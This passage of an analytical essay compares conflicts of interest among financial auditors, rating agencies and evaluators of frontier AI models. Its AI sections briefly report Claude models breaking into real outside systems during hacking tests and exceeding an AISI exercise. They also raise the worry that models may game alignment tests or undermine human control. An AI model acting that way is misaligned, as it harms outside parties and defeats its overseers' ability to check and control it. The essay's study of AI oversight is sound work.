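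In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator information about its audits and access to its files, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. This may be the most useful ruling for anyone suing EY. The administrator can recover more than the €4 million cap only by proving intent, and proof of what an auditor knew is most likely to be in the auditor's own notes and emails. Getting access took five years of litigation; the text of the judgment in WPK Magazin (2026) records that the administrator's side first demanded the files in September 2020. None of these rulings decides whether EY owes anyone damages.

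Soon after the scandal, Germany changed the cap on auditors' liability for audits of listed companies. On 1 July 2021, it raised the cap for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. The change does not apply to the Wirecard audits. APAS reportedly considered some of EY's work grossly negligent but found no proof of criminal intent. That finding would have left the cap in place under the old law, but under the new one Wirecard's administrator could have claimed the full loss to the company.

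The reform also makes it riskier for auditors to skip basic checks. Under the old cap, an auditor who never checked a bank balance was liable for at most €4 million, while one who checked, found no money there and kept quiet faced unlimited liability. Today, skipping such a basic check may well count as gross negligence, to which no cap applies.

Germany's institute of public auditors, IDW, opposed the change in a submission to the Bundestag, arguing that unlimited liability for gross negligence would be impossible to insure and would put young people off the profession. Lenz, a professor of auditing, told the Bundestag that the higher limits would give auditors an effective incentive to take care. Both may be right. An uninsurable risk is a strong reason to be careful, but it weighs most on smaller firms, which might give up listed clients and leave that market to the four largest. Shareholders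 gained little, because the claim against the auditor still belongs to the company.

### How the rating agencies avoided liability

American courts long treated credit ratings much like newspaper editorials, as opinions on matters of public concern that the First Amendment protects. To win a lawsuit, an investor had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The agencies rated Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy, and in 2005 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim over those ratings on free-speech grounds.

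The argument was weaker for mortgage securities, which agencies often helped banks design and then rated for a few professional buyers. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a suit by investors in Cheyne, a fund that held such securities. She held that ratings given to a select group of investors lacked the protection that public ratings might have.

In 2010, Congress tried to go further by making rating agencies liable in the same way as auditors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an auditor that consents to the use of its opinion in an offering document becomes liable as an expert. An SEC rule had exempted rating agencies from this liability since the early 1980s, and the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents.

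This froze part of the market. SEC rules required the offering document for a publicly sold asset-backed security to disclose any rating that the sale depended on, and issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent. Ford's lending arm, which regularly sold securities backed by car loans, had to delay a sale. On 22 July 2010, a day after the president signed the act, SEC staff told Ford that they would not object if it left the ratings out. They allowed this for six months at first, then extended it indefinitely in November. The expert liability Congress had voted for therefore never applied in practice.

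The agencies could win this contest because government rules required their product. When the law requires an examiner's signature, the examiner can respond to a new liability by refusing to sign, and the regulator then has to choose between enforcing the liability and keeping the market open. Congress might have avoided the problem by dropping the disclosure requirement first, or by barring the agencies from withholding consent.

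The rest of Dodd-Frank still exposed the agencies to more lawsuits and penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information than before. The threat of punishment for ratings that are too high can make an agency cautious without making it more accurate.

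Prosecutors eventually won settlements from the rating agencies without relying on expert liability. The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 under a 1989 law against frauds that affect banks. S&P argued that its public statements about its independence and objectivity were "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. The judge rejected this argument, and in February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million and acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some securities than the one it had published. Neither agency admitted breaking the law.

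S&P's 2015 settlement was large, about five times its 2006 revenue from rating mortgage securities and related CDOs. But it came eight years after the crash, and the company paid it, not the managers who had set policy during the boom. Someone at S&P in 2006 would therefore have had little reason to risk that year's bonus to avoid such a settlement.

### Does a bad reputation cost an auditor money?

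Even without lawsuits, an auditor might behave honestly if scandals drove its clients away, as DeAngelo's theory assumes. The Enron scandal offers a way to test this. If distrust of Andersen made investors trust its other clients' accounts less, those companies' share prices should have fallen.

*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell by more than market movements would explain in the days after 10 January 2002, when Andersen admitted destroying Enron documents. Shares in clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell most. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) found similar falls around the news of Andersen's indictment, and larger ones where the fees a client paid Andersen gave investors reason to doubt its independence.

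In *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) disputed the reputation explanation. Many of Andersen's Houston clients were energy companies, and other bad news about energy came out on the same days. After allowing for such news and for differences between industries, the study found little sign that investors had marked down Andersen's clients because Andersen audited them. It is hard for a share-price study to separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together.

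The American evidence is also hard to interpret for a second reason. Investors in a failed company can sue its auditor, so an auditor with money is partly a form of insurance for them. As Andersen headed for collapse, its clients' shareholders were losing that insurance as well as a trusted signature on the accounts, and a fall in the share price could reflect either loss.

Germany and Japan offer cleaner tests of whether reputation matters, because shareholders there rarely won anything from auditors by suing them. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines ComROAD, a German technology company that invented most of its sales while KPMG audited it. As the scandal emerged in 2002, shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% relative to the market, and more of those clients than usual dropped KPMG that year. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*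 (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) reports that about a quarter of the clients of ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, left after the government suspended it for two months over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Some may have left because a suspended firm could not do their audits, but many other clients stayed.

Reputation therefore seems to matter to auditors, even without lawsuits. As a deterrent, though, it depends on bad audits being exposed. KPMG lost nothing until ComROAD collapsed, and by then the false accounts had already caused harm. KPMG also remained one of the largest auditors in Germany, where Wirecard's supervisory board later chose it to check on EY. Because there are only four large firms, a company that leaves one over a scandal will often move to another that has also had one.

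Clients also differ in how much they care about their auditor's reputation. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that the companies that left Andersen soonest had more analyst and press coverage, more institutional investors and a greater need to raise money. Companies under less scrutiny may be content to keep an auditor with a poor reputation. Rating agencies have even less to fear from a damaged reputation, because many rules and contracts require a rating. Moody's and S&P still dominate credit ratings overall, despite their failure on mortgage securities.

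### What inspectors check

Until 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte did Andersen's last review and gave it a clean report, which Andersen published in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Congress then created the PCAOB to inspect the firms instead. The PCAOB can also punish firms that break its rules. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that it oversees the auditors of both listed companies and brokers.

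The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies and every three years if it audits fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, read the files and question the auditors. They choose many because the client or the industry looks risky, so the results don't represent the firm's work as a whole. Part I.A of the public report covers the most serious cases, in which the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

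The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a Part I.A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. An auditor who forgets to check a bank balance has done a deficient audit even if the money is there. In the Gujarat back-checks a second team measured the pollution again, whereas a PCAOB inspector mostly examines what the auditor did. Examining the auditor's work could be enough to catch a case like Wirecard, since each year's file would have had no reply from the bank. It would help less if the client had supplied a complete set of convincing forgeries.

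Inspectors also see only a small part of a large firm's work. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 companies, and inspectors examine 64 of those audits and would recognise a false report half the time. Any one false report then has about a 3% chance of being found this way. In the earlier example, an auditor with $50 million of future profit at stake did better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above about 8%. Inspection would raise the chance of exposure from 5% to roughly 8%, just short of that threshold. However, inspectors would be more likely to examine the audit of a risky client.

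An inspector's finding also harms an audit firm less than a public scandal does. The PCAOB's public inspection reports do not name the clients, and the law keeps criticism of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. The secrecy gives firms a reason to fix problems, but it also means that clients and investors learn little about which firm is best. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no sign that audit firms gained or lost clients because of these reports.

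### Do inspected firms audit better?

The best evidence comes from comparing foreign auditors that PCAOB inspectors could visit with those they couldn't. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but China and, for some years, several European countries did not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and that their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

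The two groups did not differ in this way before inspectors had access, so the gap is less likely to reflect only better auditors in more open countries. Countries that admitted inspectors may have tightened other rules around the same time, and the signs of manipulation come partly from accruals, which are an imperfect measure. But auditors themselves decide whether to issue warnings and report weaknesses, and both decisions shifted in the direction inspection was meant to push them.

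Large American companies must have their auditor judge their internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) compared what inspectors found at each audit firm from year to year. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's work on controls, the firm then gave more clients a failing verdict, including more of those whose accounts were misstated at the time and who therefore deserved to fail. The firms therefore don't seem to have been failing clients at random just to look strict. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

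Inspection may also drive bad auditors out of the market. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. Compared with the firms that stayed, those that left followed PCAOB rules less closely and had worse inspection and peer review reports. Their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor. Other parts of the reforms also made small audits less profitable, so the exits can't all be attributed to inspections.

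These studies provide stronger evidence for inspection than exists for firm rotation or bans on consulting. They do not show that inspection prevents disasters, because frauds on the scale of Enron are too rare to test this, and auditors may have improved most at the tasks inspectors usually check.

### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

Inspection deters only if auditors don't know which files the inspectors will read. Around 2015, KPMG had one of the worst inspection records among the large firms, and it hired staff from the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, some of these hires gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They had taken the lists with them or got them from a former colleague still at the PCAOB. KPMG staff used the lists to review those audits and revise the working papers after the firm had issued its opinions.

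A KPMG partner who learned of the leak in early 2017 reported it, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed those involved. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors, including partners, had shared answers to internal training exams, some of which were required by an earlier SEC settlement.

The leak made the firm's inspection results look better than its work, and it did not improve the hundreds of audits that were not on the lists. A low deficiency rate is therefore ambiguous, because a firm can lower its rate by auditing well or by finding out which audits the inspectors will see. The senior people who sought the lists worked in the department responsible for audit quality and were judged partly by those rates. The PCAOB employee who leaked some of the information was hoping for a job at KPMG, much as a rating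 analyst might hope for one at a bank.

### Falling deficiency rates and a new board

In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The rates were much higher at the next two largest firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before.

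Auditors of brokerage firms have an even worse record. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

EY improved the most. Inspectors faulted 46% of the EY audits they reviewed in the 2022 inspections (Brasseur 2024). They faulted 18 of 64 (28%) in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If 28% of EY's audits had still been deficient and inspectors had picked 64 at random, the chance of finding three or fewer would have been about one in 500,000, so luck can be ruled out. Either EY's audits got much better, or the inspectors chose easier ones or judged them more gently.

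CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical of the first explanation. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate for the four firms would have been about 17%, twice what the inspectors reported. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but it published none for this one. The lack of a study does not prove that the inspectors' standards changed, and firms had been spending heavily to improve their results. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the CAQ, the audit profession's own body, treats the lower rates as meaningful progress but warns that inspections do not fully assess a firm's quality. To find out whether the standard had changed, reviewers could re-mark a sample of the 2024 and 2025 files without knowing which year each came from.

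In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate. That July the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's head, Erica Williams, who had pursued audit firms more aggressively than her predecessors. On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, to replace her (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Three of the other four board members are also new.

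Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* expected the new board to reflect more of the auditing profession's views. Former auditors know where audits go wrong, and most inspectors need that experience. But an inspectorate run by people from the firms it inspects can be captured, just as an auditor can. Logothetis, the new chair, took over after the 2025 inspections, so he can't be responsible for how inspectors chose their files, although the board issued the reports under him.

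The board's budget has also fallen, to $362 million for 2026, 9% less than the year before, with $6 million less for inspections and $4 million less for enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. Penalties had already fallen in 2025. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*, which summarizes figures from the consultancy Brattle, puts the total that the SEC and PCAOB imposed on auditors that year at $17.9 million, 66% less than in 2024. Almost all of the PCAOB's penalties in 2025 came before Williams left. A few large cases can greatly change one year's total, but $17.9 million across the whole profession is small for firms that each earn billions.

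Logothetis has called changing the inspections his "No. 1 priority". He wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and accounts, which he thinks could let them inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know more than the PCAOB about which of their clients are risky. Andersen's staff, for instance, had privately calculated how much of Enron's income came from its riskiest accounting. But if inspectors rely mainly on a firm's own assessments to choose audits, the firm gains some influence over which ones they read, and at KPMG the quality department misused its knowledge of which audits inspectors would read. Inspectors would have to pick some audits at random, without the firm's help, to check whether its assessments can be trusted.

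## How are auditors of frontier AI models chosen, paid and given access today?

Developers of frontier models mostly choose their own examiners, as listed companies do, but don't always pay them. These arrangements are still largely voluntary because the first laws requiring outside audits are only starting to take effect.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive it. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it excludes evaluators that hold shares in the company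 they evaluate.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic shows how hard it is to define independence. Accenture helps businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture is so large that Anthropic can account for only a small part of its revenue, but Enron also accounted for only a small part of Andersen's revenue.

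### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, so no developer can directly cut off its income. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

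METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text that developers charge for, so free tokens are free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they are worth millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator that takes them isn't financially independent. They make METR less dependent on developers than cash would, because METR uses them for research and engineering and can't pay salaries with them. METR could also buy tokens for models already on sale, but money alone won't get it access to unreleased models.

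Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users or developers. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay market rates, and Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investment from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on that developer's evaluation. These rules resemble those for financial auditors, and under both the client still pays the fee. Apollo presents this as the best arrangement until the field develops others. The Gujarat experiment showed one advantage of paying a proper fee, which is that auditors who are paid less than the cost of measuring may not measure.

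Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, and a rule against evaluators holding shares in developers would not cover investments made by an evaluator's investors.

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2026 AISI published unflattering results from a hacking exercise it had set Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The report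 was also awkward for AISI, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on.

Government evaluators can still have conflicting interests. Britain has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that are partly meant to attract investment. In 2025 CAISI published a critical assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the assessment suited American policy. It may well have been right, but a government that wants domestic developers to succeed might be slower to criticise them.

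### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

An evaluator's undisclosed funding from a developer led to a dispute over a mathematics test. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of difficult original mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

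Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. After a contractor complained online in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

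Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Several differences between the tests could explain why OpenAI's own score was higher. The released model was not the one OpenAI had announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But the secrecy clearly damaged independence in appearance, because readers had assumed that the new test on which OpenAI reported an impressive score was somebody else's.

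Epoch has since disclosed what OpenAI owns and can see. When it added a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it kept 20 of them from OpenAI. A model that had trained on the other 30 should do noticeably worse on those 20, so they serve as a kind of back-check. Epoch also tells prospective supporters that it doesn't lobby or push a policy agenda, but neutrality on policy would not have prevented the FrontierMath dispute.

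### Many private tests, one public score

The closest parallel to rating shopping comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

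Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Meta showed several models to one examiner and could discard the results it didn't like, just as a bank can when it shops for ratings by showing one security to several agencies.

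LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that the study had overstated the advantage. Some of the gain from testing many versions is real, because the version that scores highest may be a better model. Cohere, whose researchers led the study, also had an interest in the outcome because its models compete on the leaderboard.

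Meta's conduct is harder to defend on those grounds, because the version that ranked second was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not met its expectations of developers, and changed its rules to make them clearer.

LMArena's incentives have changed since it began as a university project. It became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to model developers that September. It now earns money from companies whose products it ranks, as Moody's and S&P have done since the 1970s.

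### Access as leverage

A developer can put pressure on an evaluator it doesn't pay by denying it access to the next model. Suppose donors give an evaluator $20 million a year because it can test unreleased models from four developers, and would give $5 million less for each developer that denied it access. In the earlier incentive model, V would be $5 million a year for each developer, even though none of them pays the evaluator. Losing access might also cause staff who joined to study the newest models to leave.

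Evaluators also have fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while a large accounting firm that loses one client has hundreds of others. When a listed American company changes auditors, it has to announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor. A developer that invited an evaluator voluntarily can usually stop inviting it without any such disclosure.

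A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without excluding it, by limiting its time with a model, sharing fewer documents or answering questions slowly. OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with o3 before its release in 2025. Wirecard used delay against KPMG, but KPMG could at least report that it had been unable to verify the revenue. An evaluator that only runs tests may not know what information it is missing.

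Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges is right about the legal position, but a developer that expelled METR after a critical report would draw attention to the report, and Anthropic has publicly promised access. Developers can't cut off access to models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they have published. CAISI could download DeepSeek's weights and test them without asking.

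Giving an evaluator access can also uncover problems before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found the fourth incident eventually, but it found the missing set because it needed to give METR complete records.

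### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of whether an unpaid evaluator will criticise a developer it depends on for access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other things, the danger from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm without being noticed and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report.

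METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version they read also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

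Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. This is good evidence of independence. METR published its doubts about Anthropic, whereas Andersen kept its worst doubts about Enron's accounting from Enron's directors. But readers see only the reviews that a developer allows, and can't tell from those whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

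The review also rested on little evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were judging Anthropic's argument largely on facts that Anthropic had selected. This is like a financial auditor assessing a company's cash from its managers' description of the bank statements. METR could find weak reasoning from the report alone, but it would have struggled to find a false statement.

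Better access would not fully solve this, because the methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, is wary of the words "verifying" and "auditing". She explains that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them.

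METR had more information for a study it published two weeks later on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had shared the private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

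One of those conclusions went against Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not false, and only someone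 who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

The terms on which METR publishes have changed a good deal since its first tests:

| METR's work | What METR saw | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Models before release | Non-disclosure agreements gave METR no right to publish |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the report |
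| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and redacted nothing |
| Research speed-up, 5 November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR gained rights over this period, but the public did not always see more. Deeper access tends to give a reviewer better grounds for its verdict, but it also exposes the reviewer to more secrets that the developer may redact, so a smaller share of the evidence is published. Readers then have to trust METR's account of what is missing, which METR has usually provided. After the GPT-5 report, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been left out, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. For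 a review in March 2026, METR (2026) described the non-public evidence it had received, which included five passages missing from Anthropic's public report.

In May 2026, METR also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). It then issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have handled this in private.

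The access that Anthropic announced in October goes further, giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six people can't watch all of a company that employs thousands, though they can choose where to look. They will also spend their days among the people whose work they judge, and partner rotation in finance is meant to interrupt long familiarity of this kind.

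### Personal ties and job moves

Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would have to step aside.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and it supported the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR seems to have mostly ended its connection with Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant to reach METR all along,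 but concedes that there is no proof.

METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Outsiders can check only part of this, because METR's confidentiality rules sort information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels, and only the lowest is public (METR, 2026). None of the ties that Gyges lists shows that METR softened a finding. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it did not, although a biased reviewer could still criticise a company too gently.

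People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before that. In the other direction, Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI developers. Experience at a developer teaches an evaluator where problems are likely to be, and few people have the skills without it. Judging from the study of rating analysts by Cornaggia and colleagues, the greater danger comes from examiners who hope to be hired by the companies they examine.

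These examples don't show whether the hope of being hired by a developer affects AI evaluations. Unlike rating agencies, AI evaluators rarely give comparable verdicts on the same subject, so an evaluator who was lenient toward a future employer would be hard to detect.

The disputes over METR, FrontierMath and the leaderboard have produced no evidence that an evaluator found a danger and concealed it. This is less reassuring than it would be in finance, where Enron and Wirecard eventually ran out of money and investigators then read the auditors' files. A model that an evaluator wrongly passed may do no visible harm for years, and in the meantime the developer decides who sees the evidence.

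## Do the new AI audit laws repeat finance's arrangement?

The new laws largely repeat finance's arrangement. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier AI developers, California has written rules for AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would license them. Under all three, a company can choose and pay its own auditor. They differ in how they handle the resulting conflict of interest. The bill in Congress would supervise auditors most closely, but it would also protect them from almost every lawsuit.

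### Illinois will audit developers' promises

California and New York already had laws on frontier AI. Both make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly added an audit requirement in SB 315, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

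The audit centres on the developer's safety framework, a published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists subjects the framework must cover, such as dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity, but the developer decides how strict its commitments are. Because the auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", a developer that breaks its commitments can fail, but one is unlikely to fail because its commitments are weak.

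This narrow question is at least fairly easy to answer. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised is a matter of record, like whether Wirecard's cash was in the bank, so two honest auditors should usually agree.

The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. The term clearly covers shares, but it may not cover an auditor that sells the developer other services, as Andersen sold consulting to Enron, or one that has built part of its own business on the developer's models, as Accenture has with Claude.

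The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking and copying and make the auditor read everything on its premises. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they could also leave the auditor with few records of its work. Investigators learned much of what Andersen knew about Chewco from Andersen's working papers, and anyone who later tried to check an Illinois audit this way might find little to read.

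Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the developer may make the same redactions even when the attorney general asks for the report. However, the legislators exempted any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so they seem to have expected the state to obtain some.

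A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The act sets no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor, creates no licence that the auditor could lose, and appoints nobody to inspect the auditor's work. It requires only that the auditor have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety.

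Few organisations will qualify as auditors. Latham & Watkins expect financial auditors to lack the AI expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. A small pool of auditors would make it harder for a developer to find a lenient one, but it would also leave each auditor dependent on a few possible clients.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

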